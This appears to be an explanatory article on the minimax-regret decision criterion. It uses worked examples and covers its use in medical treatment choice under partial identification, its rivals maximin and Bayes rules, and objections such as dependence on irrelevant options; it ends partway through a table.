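# Minimax regret over contexts a policy cannot tell apart

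## The objective and the rules it competes with

Minimax regret is a criterion for choosing how to act when the result depends on facts the decision maker does not know. A plan's regret, for each way the facts could be, is how much less it earns than the best plan for those facts. The criterion selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The idea comes from mid-twentieth-century statistics. Economists now use it to study the choice of medical treatments on incomplete evidence, and machine-learning researchers use it to train systems that must work in settings unlike those their training data came from. Its two main rivals are maximising the average payoff over the possibilities and maximising the worst-case payoff.

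### Contexts, policies and regret

A context is a fixed environment, which the agent may or may not be able to identify. Statisticians call it a state of nature, and other fields call it a model, level or scenario. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may be randomised. The value of a policy π in a context θ, written V(π, θ), is the expected total reward π earns there.

*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) defines these quantities for an agent that acts over a fixed number of steps, where each action can affect the next state. The agent can use a history-dependent policy, which chooses actions based on the whole episode so far and can learn the context by acting. A context-dependent policy chooses actions based on what it observes about the context, which may be nothing.

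V*(θ) is the best value attainable in θ by a policy that is given the context. The regret of π in θ is V*(θ) − V(π, θ), which is never negative. This benchmark uses information that π lacks, and attaining it in two contexts, θ₁ and θ₂, may require quite different policies. Often no single policy attains both V*(θ₁) and V*(θ₂), so even an agent that makes no mistakes can have some regret.

Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, uses a distinction that the economist Tjalling Koopmans drew in 1949 between two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from having a small sample and fades as observations accumulate. The second would remain even if one knew the full probability distribution that generates the observations. The contexts that count are those consistent with that full knowledge, and they form the identified set, Θ. Only stronger assumptions or a different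 kind of data can shrink Θ. Contexts that produce the same observations are indistinguishable to a policy, so it must behave the same way in all of them.

The objective is

min over policies π of max over contexts θ in Θ of [ V*(θ) − V(π, θ) ].

A policy that attains this minimum is a minimax-regret policy. If its worst regret is above zero because it cannot tell some contexts apart, that regret is the irreducible regret. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, interprets maximum regret as a distance from the optimum, so the minimax-regret choice is "uniformly nearest to optimal among the feasible actions".

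### One choice under competing rules

An agent must choose once between left and right, with no observation to tell it which of two contexts it is in. Going left earns a reward of 10 in context 1 and 0 in context 2, while going right earns 0 in context 1 and 4 in context 2. Almost everyone accepts that an agent should reject an action if some alternative does at least as well in every context and better in one. That principle doesn't rule out any choice here, because making left more likely raises the expected reward in context 1 and lowers it in context 2.

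Let p be the probability of going left. The policy's value is 10p in context 1 and 4(1 − p) in context 2. The benchmarks are 10 and 4, so the regrets are 10(1 − p) and 4p. Raising p lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 10(1 − p) = 4p gives p = 5/7, with a regret of 20/7, about 2.86, in both contexts.

The maximin policy maximises its lowest value across contexts. Here it equalises the values instead of the regrets. Setting 10p = 4(1 − p) gives p = 2/7, and the agent expects 20/7 in either context. The policy goes right more often than left, favouring the context where less is at stake, because left pays so much in context 1 that a small probability of going left brings the value there up to that of context 2.

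An average-case policy maximises mean value under a fixed distribution of contexts, such as the mix an agent met in training. With equal weights, the mean is 5p + 2(1 − p). This increases with p, so the agent always goes left and has a regret of 4 in context 2. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected value under a stated prior over contexts and updates the prior on what it observes. When there is nothing to observe, the calculation is the same as for the average-case policy, except that the weights express a belief.

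| Policy | Probability of left | Value in context 1 | Value in context 2 | Regret in context 1 | Regret in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 5/7 | 7.14 | 1.14 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Maximin | 2/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 7.14 | 1.14 |
| Equal-weight average | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each policy is best by its own measure, so the table shows the trade-offs between them but not which one to use. If context 1 occurs once in a thousand times, and the agent has good reason to believe so, always going right earns 3.996 on average. The minimax-regret policy earns about 1.15, because it ignores how likely each context is. The case for it therefore depends on having no trustworthy weights for the contexts, or on needing a guarantee that also holds in the rare one.

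Adding the same amount to both payoffs in one context can change the maximin policy but not the minimax-regret policy. Suppose both payoffs in context 2 rise by 100, so that left pays 100 there and right pays 104. The regrets stay the same, so the minimax-regret policy does too. The maximin policy changes from going left with probability 2/7 to always going left, because context 1 is now the worse context whatever the agent does. This is odd because the agent's choice has no effect on whether it receives the extra 100. Minimax regret avoids this problem, but its benchmark depends on which actions are available, so adding a new action can change the choice among the old ones.

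### The formula for two actions

Nothing in the calculation depended on the numbers 10 and 4. Let left beat right by a in context 1, and let right beat left by b in context 2. The regrets are a(1 − p) and bp, and they are equal at

p = a/(a + b), where the worst regret is ab/(a + b).

Manski gives the same result for any number of contexts. Here a is left's largest lead over right in any context of the identified set, and b is right's largest lead over left. The answer depends only on the two contexts where these leads occur.

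An agent that may not randomise has a worst regret of at least the smaller gap. In the example, its best choice is to go left and risk a regret of 4. Mixing always does better, and it helps more when the gaps are closer in size. If a = b, mixing halves the worst regret. If a = 1000 and b = 4, the agent goes left with probability 0.996 and the worst regret is 3.98, barely below 4. In general, the irreducible regret lies between half of the smaller gap and the whole of it, so one enormous gap does not make it large unless there is a gap of comparable size favouring the other action.

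The guarantee applies to expected regret. In context 1, the agent that mixes 5/7 to 2/7 still goes right two times in seven and then loses the full 10. If regret were measured after the random draw, randomizing would show no benefit. For a planner who applies the rule to a large population, p can instead be the share of people who get one treatment, and the expectation becomes an actual average.

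### The least favourable prior

Suppose the agent has a prior that assigns probability q to context 1. The benchmark term in regret does not depend on the policy, so for a fixed prior, maximising expected value is equivalent to minimising expected regret. Going right has an expected regret of 10q, and going left has an expected regret of 4(1 − q). The Bayes-optimal policy therefore goes right when q is below 2/7 and left when q is above it. Its expected regret, called the Bayes regret, is the smaller of the two amounts.

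As q increases from 0, the Bayes regret rises as 10q until q = 2/7, then falls as 4(1 − q). It is 2 at q = 1/2 and peaks at 20/7, which equals the minimax regret. The prior q = 2/7 is therefore the least favourable prior, the one that makes the best policy's expected regret largest. For gaps a and b, the least favourable prior is q = b/(a + b), which puts more weight on the context with the smaller gap.

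Half of this agreement is easy to prove. A policy's average regret under any prior cannot exceed its largest regret. Hence the Bayes regret under any prior at all is a floor beneath the minimax regret, and one can certify that a certain loss is unavoidable by exhibiting a single prior. The other half, that some prior raises the floor all the way up, is the minimax theorem:

min over randomised policies of the largest regret = max over priors of the smallest expected regret.

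John von Neumann proved the theorem for games in which both players have finitely many strategies. It applies here if we imagine an opponent who picks the context while the agent picks the policy. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, extended the theory to infinite sets. He acknowledged that nature can hardly be said to want anything, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. For agents that act over many steps, Bongole and colleagues prove the equality when there are finitely many states, actions and contexts, regret is bounded, and the agent may randomise over policies. They also cover infinitely many contexts, provided that the contexts form a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges) and that each policy's regret is bounded and varies continuously with the context.

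The result requires randomisation. Without it, the best worst-case regret in the example is 4 while the right-hand side is still 20/7, so the equality fails.

Wald also turned the connection into a method for finding minimax policies. If a policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and its worst-case regret is no greater than its average regret under that prior, then the policy is minimax and the prior is least favourable. Being Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior is not enough on its own. At q = 2/7, left, right and every mixture of them have the same expected regret of 20/7, so all of them are Bayes-optimal, including the policy that always goes left, which has a regret of 4 in context 2. Only p = 5/7 also keeps the regret down to 20/7 in each context.

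### Seeing something before acting

Suppose there are two more contexts. In context 3, left gives a reward of 3 and right gives 0; in context 4, left gives 0 and right gives 6. For an agent that observes nothing, the largest gap is 10 in favor of left and 6 in favor of right. The agent minimizes its worst regret by going left with probability 5/8, which brings it to 3.75.

Suppose a lamp at the fork is green in contexts 1 and 2 and red in contexts 3 and 4. The lamp splits the contexts into two cells, and the agent can solve each cell separately, since what it does on green has no effect in contexts 3 and 4. On green it goes left with probability 5/7, and its worst-case regret is 20/7. On red the gaps are 3 and 6, so it goes left with probability 1/3, and its worst-case regret is 2. The overall worst-case regret is the larger of the two, 20/7. If the lamp had a different colour in every context,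 each cell would hold one context and the regret would be zero.

On red, any probability of left between 1/21 and 10/21 keeps the regret within 20/7 and leaves the overall maximum unchanged, so the overall objective, taken literally, ranks them equally. Solving each cell separately removes this slack and gives the agent the best available guarantee for whichever colour it sees.

Manski points out that narrowing the set of contexts can never raise the minimax regret, whereas expected value under a prior may rise or fall. In the lamp example, with equal weights on the four contexts, the agent expects 3.25 before the lamp comes on, 5 after green, and 3 after red. Red shows that the agent is in a worse set of contexts, but the information is still worth having because the average of 5 and 3 is 4, which is more than 3.25.

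The split works because the lamp never errs. If the lamp is replaced in contexts 1 and 2 by a signal that names the right context four times out of five, both contexts remain possible after either signal. Solving each signal separately would give p = 5/7 both times and a worst regret of 20/7, the same as with no signal. It is better to choose the whole rule in advance, taking into account how often each signal occurs in each context. The resulting rule always goes left when the signal names context 1, goes left with probability 3/13 when it names context 2, and has a worst regret of 20/13, about 1.54. Ordinary sample data also shift the odds without ruling any context out, so Wald's theory evaluates a rule for choosing actions from data before the data arrive.

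### Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

Prediction problems are usually stated in terms of loss instead of reward, so the maximin policy is the one that minimises worst-case loss. The difference between this and minimising worst-case regret is easiest to see when the data are noisy.

Suppose a forecaster must announce one number c, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome comes from one of two populations, and the forecaster does not know which. The first has mean 0 and variance 9, and the second has mean 2 and variance 1. Expected loss is the variance plus the squared distance from c to the mean, so it is 9 + c² in the first population and 1 + (c − 2)² in the second. The worst-case loss is lowest at c = 0, where it is 9. Regret leaves out the variance, which no forecast can reduce, so it is c² in the first population and (c − 2)² in the second. At c = 0, the regret is 0 in the first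 population and 4 in the second. The worst-case regret is lowest at c = 1, where the regret is 1 in both populations.

The second population does not affect the worst-loss answer, which stays at c = 0 for any variance up to 5 in that population. The noisier population determines the answer because of its noise, which the forecaster cannot reduce. But c = 1 raises the worst expected loss from 9 to 10, so a forecaster who goes bankrupt if losses exceed 9.5 should choose c = 0 and accept the regret.

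Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this contrast for learning systems used on populations different from the one they were trained on. The established approach, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the worst-case loss over a family of target populations. Their opening example is a coin whose chance of heads μ lies between 1/2 and 1, with a forecast f scored by squared error. Minimising worst-case loss gives f = 1/2, the right forecast for the fair coin, which is the noisiest in the family. Its regret reaches 1/4 when μ = 1. Minimising worst-case regret gives f = 3/4 and a regret of at most 1/16, although the forecast of 1/2 has lower regret for any μ below 5/8.

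They also offer a case in which minimising worst-case loss arguably does better. Three candidate models have losses of 0, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5 in the first population, and of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in the second. Minimax regret selects the second model, which loses 0.5 more than the third in the second population and only slightly less in the first. Minimising worst-case loss selects the third, which looks far more sensible. However, the example depends on having to commit to one model. An agent that may randomise can use the first model 5 times in 11 and the third the rest of the time, for a worst-case regret of about 0.27 against the second model's 0.5. That mixture has a lower expected loss than the second model in both populations, so a minimax-regret agent free to randomise would never use the second model.

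Agarwal and Zhang's main theorem applies when a model is fitted to n training samples and the target populations are known reweightings of the training population. With high probability, the fitted model's regret in every target population is at most the best achievable worst-case regret plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. This term is larger when the targets put heavy weight on data that are rare in training. For squared error and a convex class of models (one that contains every average of its members), the term shrinks like 1/n. Minimising worst-case loss cannot match that rate. They construct a pair of populations in which a model fitted this way has a worst-case loss that exceeds the optimum by an amount of order 1/√n, with probability at least 2/45 for any sample size. Noise in the outcomes affects estimates of loss, but much of it cancels when one subtracts the best model's loss on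 the same data.

Their algorithm in effect searches for the least favourable prior. It keeps a weight on each target population, fits the best model to the weighted mixture, raises the weights of the populations where that model's regret is high, and repeats. For the forecaster with two populations, the solution weights each population one half, and the best forecast for that mixture is c = 1. Randomizing doesn't help here because the loss is squared error. Tossing a coin to choose between 0 and 2 would give an expected regret of 2 in each population, twice the regret of always forecasting 1.

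### Wald and Savage

In a 1939 paper, Abraham Wald proposed choosing the rule with the smallest maximum expected loss, and he developed the idea in his 1950 book. Wald calls a decision correct when its loss is zero, so if every context has a correct decision and observations cost nothing, his loss is already regret. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces the explicit definition to *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), Leonard Savage's review of the book. Savage defined loss as the most one could have earned in the true state minus what one did earn, and faulted Wald for not separating this from negative income, or payoff with the sign reversed. Minimising the largest negative income is the maximin rule, which Savage thought absurdly pessimistic because in some problems no amount of experimentation would change what the agent does. If we add to the left-right choice a context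 in which both actions have zero payoff, for example, every policy has a lowest value of zero, informed or not, while the regrets in the other contexts still separate good policies from bad. Savage defended the regret version chiefly as a compromise for groups whose members hold different beliefs about the state of the world, and adopted the word "regret", without much enthusiasm, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). By 1961 he had given up hope of basing statistics on the rule, and described the minimax theory as "an acknowledged failure".

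## Choosing a treatment when the data cannot show which works better

A health planner choosing between two treatments often faces the left-right choice without knowing the payoffs. The planner has to infer the possible survival rates from data, which may leave a range for each treatment. Economists call this partial identification, which means that the evidence and assumptions narrow a quantity to a set of values but not to a single value.

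### Outcomes that more data will not reveal

Suppose researchers give treatment B to a large random sample of patients, and 60% of them leave the study before anyone records whether they survived. Three quarters of the remaining 40% survive. If all the missing patients died, the survival rate under B is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If they all survived, it is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, shows that the gap between these two rates always equals the share of unobserved outcomes. The same holds for hospital records, because nobody can observe how a patient who received A would have done on B.

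Sampling error is a separate problem. In a study of 50 patients, chance could easily put the survival rate among those who stayed in the study far from three quarters, and a larger study would correct that. But a study a hundred times as large would lose track of about a hundred times as many patients, so the interval would still run from 0.3 to 0.9. The uncertainty that remains is the second of Koopmans's two kinds.

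Many researchers get a single survival rate by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, which here means that the missing patients survived at the same rate as the others. Survival under B is then exactly 0.75. This assumption is hard to believe if patients left because they were getting worse. Weaker assumptions can also narrow the range of possible rates. Manski gives an example in which the records of three clinicians put survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If patients of all three would respond equally well on average, the true rate must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Manski warns that stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but less reason to believe them, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

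### Dividing the patients

Suppose the older treatment, A, has the interval from the three clinicians, 0.5 to 0.6, and B has the interval from the study with missing patients, 0.3 to 0.9. B might be better by as much as 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and A by as much as 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

The maximin planner compares the lower ends of the two intervals and gives everyone A. A planner with a uniform prior over both intervals expects a survival rate of 0.55 from A and 0.6 from B, and gives everyone B. The minimax-regret planner divides the patients. If a share δ gets B, the regret is 0.4(1 − δ) when B is better by the maximum of 0.4, and 0.3δ when A is better by the maximum of 0.3. The planner minimizes the larger of these regrets by making them equal, which gives δ = 4/7 and a maximum regret of about 0.17.

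| Rule | Share given B | Lowest survival | Expected survival under the uniform prior | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Uniform prior | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Minimax regret | 4/7 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

Among 1,000 patients, the divided allocation would lead to at most about 171 more deaths than giving everyone the better treatment, whichever that is. For the best all-or-nothing choice, which is to give everyone B, that maximum is 300. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of worst-case regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation if everyone assigned to the wrong treatment were owed the benefit they missed.

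For intervals from L to U, the largest possible loss from giving patients A is U_B − L_A per patient, and the largest possible loss from giving them B is U_A − L_B. Putting these gaps into the a/(a + b) formula gives Manski's fraction,

δ = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

The denominator is the sum of the two intervals' widths, here 0.6 + 0.1. The formula applies when neither treatment is certain to be at least as good as the other and each can be at the top of its interval while the other is at the bottom. If some unknown factor raises or lowers both survival rates together, those combinations may be impossible, and the planner then has to find the largest gaps directly. Adding a third treatment would require a new calculation and could change the split between the first two.

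Maximin does not divide the patients here, because A and B can both be at their lower ends, and moving patients from A to B then only lowers survival. It mixed left and right in the earlier example because those two actions never did badly in the same context, so mixing raised the lowest value. Manski shows that, under a given prior, some single treatment is always at least as good as any mixture, so a planner who maximises expected survival has no reason to divide the patients either.

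B's share of 4/7 depends heavily on two extreme possibilities, that every missing patient survived and that every missing patient died. Opocher notes that critics often fault minimax methods for relying on implausible worst cases. If the planner assumes that between a quarter and three quarters of the missing patients survived, B's interval narrows to 0.45–0.75, its share becomes 5/8, and the worst regret falls to 0.09. Tracing half of the missing patients and finding that half of those had survived would give the same interval without that assumption. B is certain to be better if more than half of all the missing patients survived, so the planner does not need to know their exact survival rate.

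### One trial with sampling error

Planners usually face both sampling error and partial identification. Suppose a trial estimates how much a new treatment raises survival compared with the usual one, but the planner must decide for a different population. The estimate is normally distributed around the true gain in the trial population, with a standard error of σ. The planner knows that the target population's gain differs from the trial population's gain by at most k. Even if the trial had no sampling error, the target population's gain could therefore be anywhere within k of the trial population's gain. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023) use this set-up in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* and point out that it also fits some problems with missing data.

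The planner now needs a rule that sets the share of patients to treat for each estimate the trial could produce. Manski shows that if a rule always assigns treatment to everyone or no one, its regret in any context is the probability of choosing the worse treatment times the loss from doing so. A 5% chance of losing 0.4 therefore gives the same regret as a 40% chance of losing 0.05. Conventional hypothesis tests do not account for the size of the loss. They usually limit the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment to 5% while accepting a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, and Manski sees no reason why a clinician concerned with patients' welfare should want that imbalance.

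Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, found a minimax-regret rule for this problem. It has two cases:

- If k is at most σ√(π/2), about 1.25σ, treat everyone when the estimate is positive and no one when it is negative.
- If k is larger, treat the share Φ(estimate / √(2k²/π − σ²)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

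For example, the second case applies when σ = 0.05 and k = 0.10. The planner then treats half of the patients if the estimate is zero and 79% if it is 0.05. If k were 0.06, the planner would treat everyone after any positive estimate.

The cutoff comes from the worst-case regret of the rule that follows the sign. If the true gain in the trial population is −x, slightly below zero, the gain in the target population could still be as high as k − x. The sign rule withholds the treatment with probability Φ(x/σ), so its regret could be (k − x)Φ(x/σ), which equals k/2 at x = 0. As x increases from zero, the possible loss shrinks, but the rule withholds the treatment more often. The second effect is stronger exactly when k is above σ√(π/2), so above this cutoff the sign rule's worst regret exceeds k/2.

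When k is small relative to σ, the planner does not need to randomise, because the noise in the estimate already makes the choice unpredictable. With k = 0.10 and σ = 0.05, deliberately randomising lowers the worst regret only slightly, from 0.0525 under the sign rule to 0.05 under Stoye's rule. A trial 25 times as large would reduce σ to 0.01 but raise the sign rule's worst regret to about 0.079, because the estimate would have the same sign almost every time, even when that sign was wrong for the target population.

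Stoye's rule would still have a worst regret of 0.05. In the second case its worst regret is always k/2, which occurs when the true gain in the trial population is zero. The gain in the target population could then be k or −k, and the estimate cannot show which. A larger trial can lower regret in other contexts, but the worst regret stays at k/2 unless the planner learns more about how the two populations differ.

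### Combining several trials

Planners may have many trials to draw on, each from a population that differs from the target population in a different way. Ishihara and Kitagawa (2021), in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, use 14 trial estimates from eight countries to consider whether to adopt job training, subsidised employment or help with job searches. If the effects in two places differ by at most a constant C times the distance between their measured characteristics, each trial gives an interval for the effect in the target population. The interval is wider when that distance is greater, and the true effect must lie in all the intervals.

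In principle, a rule could use the 14 estimates in any way. Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, shows that for a large class of such problems, some minimax-regret rule uses only a single index, a weighted sum of the estimates. The result requires the effect in the target population and the expected estimates to be linear in the unknown parameters. It also requires the set of contexts to be convex and to include, for every context, a mirror image with all the effects reversed.

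Yata finds the index by taking one context and its mirror image and supposing that only the contexts on the line between them are possible. Only one number is then unknown, so one weighted sum of the estimates contains all the relevant information. Ruling out contexts can never raise the minimax regret, so the minimax regret on each line is a lower bound for the full problem. Yata searches for the line with the highest lower bound. If the best rule for that line has no greater regret in any other context than its maximum on the line, it is optimal for the full problem. This search is closely related to searching for the least favourable prior.

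*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) derives the weights for the several-trials problem. When the nearest trial leaves little doubt about the target population, the index gives more weight to closer and more precise trials, and none to trials beyond a certain distance. In that case, the rule treats everyone if the index is positive. But if C times the distance to the nearest trial exceeds 1.25 times that trial's standard error, the index uses only the nearest trial.

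This can exclude evidence that looks useful. In an illustration based on Ishihara and Kitagawa's data, the nearest trial is at distance 7.5 with a standard error of 3.9, and a second is at distance 7.9 with a standard error of 2.4. With C = 2.5, the nearest trial leaves a margin of 18.75 on either side, far above the cutoff of about 4.9, so the second trial gets no weight. Leaving it out does not raise the worst regret, but if the two trials disagreed sharply, the second could considerably narrow the range of possible effects.

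Ishihara and Kitagawa search only among rules that treat everyone when a weighted sum is positive and no one otherwise. This search can find the overall optimum below the cutoff, but Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no such rule is optimal above it.

### Choosing among many optimal rules

Minimax regret often fails to single out one rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the identified interval is wide enough relative to sampling error, infinitely many rules have the same lowest possible worst regret. In the one-trial problem, the worst regret occurs when the trial population's true gain is zero. Regret at that point depends only on the average share treated, so a rule that minimizes the worst regret must treat half the population on average there. The planner can vary how the rule behaves at other values of the gain, within limits, without raising the worst regret, as was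 possible after the red lamp in the earlier example.

One alternative to Stoye's rule is a straight line. It treats no one below −ρ and everyone above ρ, and between them the share rises steadily from 0 to 1. The cutoff ρ is the positive solution of

ρ = k[1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)].

With k = 0.10 and σ = 0.05, ρ is about 0.094. If the estimate is 0.05, the planner treats 77% of patients under the straight-line rule and 79% under Stoye's. If the estimate is 0.10, the planner treats everyone under the straight-line rule and 95% under Stoye's. Any weighted average of the two rules is also optimal.

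Montiel Olea and colleagues propose choosing the rule that randomises least often. They compare rules that are symmetric for positive and negative values of the index, and in which the share of patients treated rises with the index and changes fastest near zero. Among the minimax-regret rules of this kind, the straight-line rule divides patients over the narrowest range of estimates. It divides them only when the estimated interval, the estimate plus or minus k, includes both gains and losses. When k is above the cutoff, Stoye's rule always leaves at least a few patients on each treatment.

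The difference is clearest in a trial so large that sampling error is negligible. Suppose it shows a gain of 0.15, so with k = 0.10 the gain in the target population is between 0.05 and 0.25. The new treatment is then certain to be better on average, yet Stoye's rule still withholds it from about 3% of patients, while the straight-line rule gives it to everyone. In this limit, the fraction of patients the straight-line rule assigns to the new treatment equals Manski's fraction for a known interval.

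Montiel Olea and colleagues also compare the rules by finding the worst regret separately for each possible true effect in the nearest trial's population. For the values in their illustration, the straight-line rule does better than Stoye's rule for almost every true effect. The advantage holds for a wide range of k and σ, but for some values Stoye's rule does better when the true effect is close to zero.

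A planner can also use the straight line to find how much unmeasured bias to tolerate before dividing patients. Suppose an observational study gives a positive estimate equal to one standard error. If the possible bias from an unrecorded cause exceeds one standard error, the estimated interval includes harm. Under the straight-line rule, the planner still treats everyone until the possible bias reaches about 1.46 standard errors.

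Two other common criteria are much less useful to the planner here. Rejecting any rule that another rule always matches and sometimes beats eliminates nothing in these problems. Even a rule that treats patients only when the estimate is negative remains, because in some contexts the target population responds in the opposite way from the trial population. Under maximin, keeping everyone on the usual treatment is optimal whatever the trials find, because the new treatment could always turn out to be worse.

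### Squaring the regret

A guaranteed loss of 0.1 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 1 have the same expected regret. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, propose squaring regret before averaging it over possible samples. The result equals the variance of regret plus the square of its average, so large but infrequent losses count for more.

They give the example of a treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures, scored as +1 and −1, against a status quo worth zero. A rule that follows the sign of the average treats everyone, but it would treat no one if one success had been a failure. Their rule treats 54% of patients in the first case and 46% in the second. The only reason for hedging here is sampling error, since a large enough sample would reveal which option is better.

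This protection raises the average regret. Kitagawa and colleagues compare the rules on a single observation from a normal distribution with mean and variance 1, where treating everyone is best and treating no one has a regret of 1. The sign rule has a mean regret of 0.159 and a 16% chance of a regret of 1. Their rule has a higher mean regret, 0.209, but a lower standard deviation, 0.270 compared with 0.365, and only a 1.4% chance of a regret above 0.95.

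The 2023 paper adds the identified interval. If t is the estimate divided by its standard error, the optimal share is

e^(2at) / (1 + e^(2at)).

The number a is about 1.23 when k = 0 and falls towards zero as k/σ rises, which moves the share closer to one half for any given estimate. The rule always divides the patients, whereas Stoye's does so only above the cutoff. For ordinary regret above the cutoff, the least favourable prior sets the trial population's gain to zero, so the trial is uninformative. For squared regret, it puts equal weight on gains of aσ and −aσ, so the trial still provides some information.

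For the trial with σ = 0.05 and k = 0.10, a is about 0.47. The rules then treat the following shares:

| Estimated gain | Sign of the estimate | Stoye | Straight line | Squared regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 79% | 77% | 72% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 87% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 94% |

Under a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, everyone would stay on the usual treatment until the estimate reached about 0.098. Squaring the regret would not change the 4/7 in the example with A and B, because the planner there knows the intervals exactly and divides a large group. Regret therefore does not vary from sample to sample, and minimising the largest regret also minimises its square.

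### Treating like patients differently

All of these fractions can lead a planner to give different treatments to patients who look identical in the data. Montiel Olea and colleagues say planners may be reluctant to do this because it can be inconvenient and people may find it unfair. Dividing the patients also guarantees that some get the worse treatment. In the example with A and B, 3/7 of patients get it if B is better, and 4/7 if A is better.

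Manski replies that the planner could make either of two errors, choosing A when B is better or B when A is better. Giving everyone the same treatment rules out one error, but the other would affect the whole group. Dividing the patients makes either error possible but limits it to part of the group. In the example, dividing them lowers the largest possible loss from 0.3 to 0.17.

That reply is about total harm, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks equal treatment matters in itself. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, discusses a possible social preference for equal treatment as a deontological issue, meaning one about what is right apart from the consequences. Assigning patients by lottery gives each the same chance of receiving B, but their treatments still differ. A single lottery for the whole group, with a 4/7 chance of B, would treat everyone alike and have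 the same worst expected regret of 0.17. But it would risk losing 0.3 or 0.4 across the whole group, a risk that dividing the patients avoids.

A planner could also use, for example, the third decimal place of the estimate in place of a random draw to decide whether to treat everyone or no one. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that such rules can come arbitrarily close to the performance of an optimal randomised rule, but regard them as unnatural because a slightly better estimate could switch the decision from treating everyone to treating no one. The straight-line rule they prefer is a compromise that first minimises the worst regret and then divides patients as seldom as possible.

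Whether patients can be divided between treatments also depends on who is deciding. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) distinguishes a clinician, who picks one dose, from a public-health planner, who can give different doses to different shares of a population. In that set-up, the clinician has to accept the higher worst-case regret that comes with choosing a single dose.

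A planner who treats successive groups of patients has another reason to divide them. The planner can divide the first group, observe the results and adjust the shares for the next, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. If the planner assigns A and B at random and follows up every patient, the first group supplies the outcomes that were missing before. With enough patients, both intervals would shrink almost to single points, and later groups could all receive the better treatment. This works only if the outcomes arrive before the next decision and later patients respond as the earlier ones did.

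## When a new option or new information reverses the choice

When a third treatment becomes available, a planner who uses minimax regret may have to divide patients differently between the first two, even if nobody will receive the third. Many choice theorists count this against the rule. They also object that an agent can use the rule to choose a plan, carry out the first step, then apply the rule again and abandon the plan.

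### An option that nobody chooses

An agent must choose one option without randomising. Option A yields 6 in context 1 and 3 in context 2, while option B yields 4 and 6. The best available payoff is 6 in both contexts. A falls short of it by at most 3 and B by at most 2, so the agent chooses B.

Then option C becomes available, which pays 9 in context 1 and nothing in context 2.

| Option | Payoffs | Regrets without C | Regrets with C | Worst regret with C |
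|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3 | 0, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B | 4, 6 | 2, 0 | 5, 0 | 5 |
| C | 9, 0 | – | 0, 6 | 6 |

C has the largest worst regret, so the agent does not choose it. But C raises the benchmark in context 1 from 6 to 9, which adds 3 to the regret of both A and B there. B's worst regret rises from 2 to 5. A's regret in context 1 rises from 0 to 3, the same as its regret in context 2, so its worst regret stays at 3 and the agent switches from B to A. The same switch happens whenever C's payoff in context 1 is between 7 and 12. Below 7 the agent stays with B, and above 12 it chooses C.

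Without C, an agent that may randomise would choose A with probability 2/5 and B with probability 3/5. Once C is available, the best mixture is B with probability 6/11 and C with probability 5/11, with a worst regret of about 2.73. Randomising does not remove the problem, although this change looks less strange because the agent now uses the new option. If C paid −2 in context 2 instead of 0, the agent would never use it, but adding C would still move the agent from its mixture of A and B to choosing A every time.

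Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give an example in which a new option makes an agent more reckless. A delivery robot has fallen down some stairs and broken either one or ten of its 1,000 cupcakes. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten, so continuing earns 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes pays 0. Opening the container to count the damage costs 4,999, after which the robot can continue or go back, whichever is better. Counting has the lowest worst regret, 4,999. If the robot is also offered a bet that wins 20,000 if one cupcake is broken and loses 20,000 if ten are, the worst regret of counting rises to 14,999, while that of continuing stays at 10,000. The robot then continues without counting, even though it does not take the bet.

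These choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change how an agent ranks the existing ones. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection to minimax regret in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others.

### What the other rules give up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for choosing without probabilities by the axioms they satisfy, meaning conditions that one might expect of any reasonable rule. Maximin, minimax regret and equal-weight averaging all produce a consistent ranking within a given menu. They ignore the labels on options and contexts, and they prefer an option that pays more in every context. They differ on three other axioms:

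| Change that should not affect the ranking | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a new option (row adjunction) | Satisfies | Violates | Satisfies |
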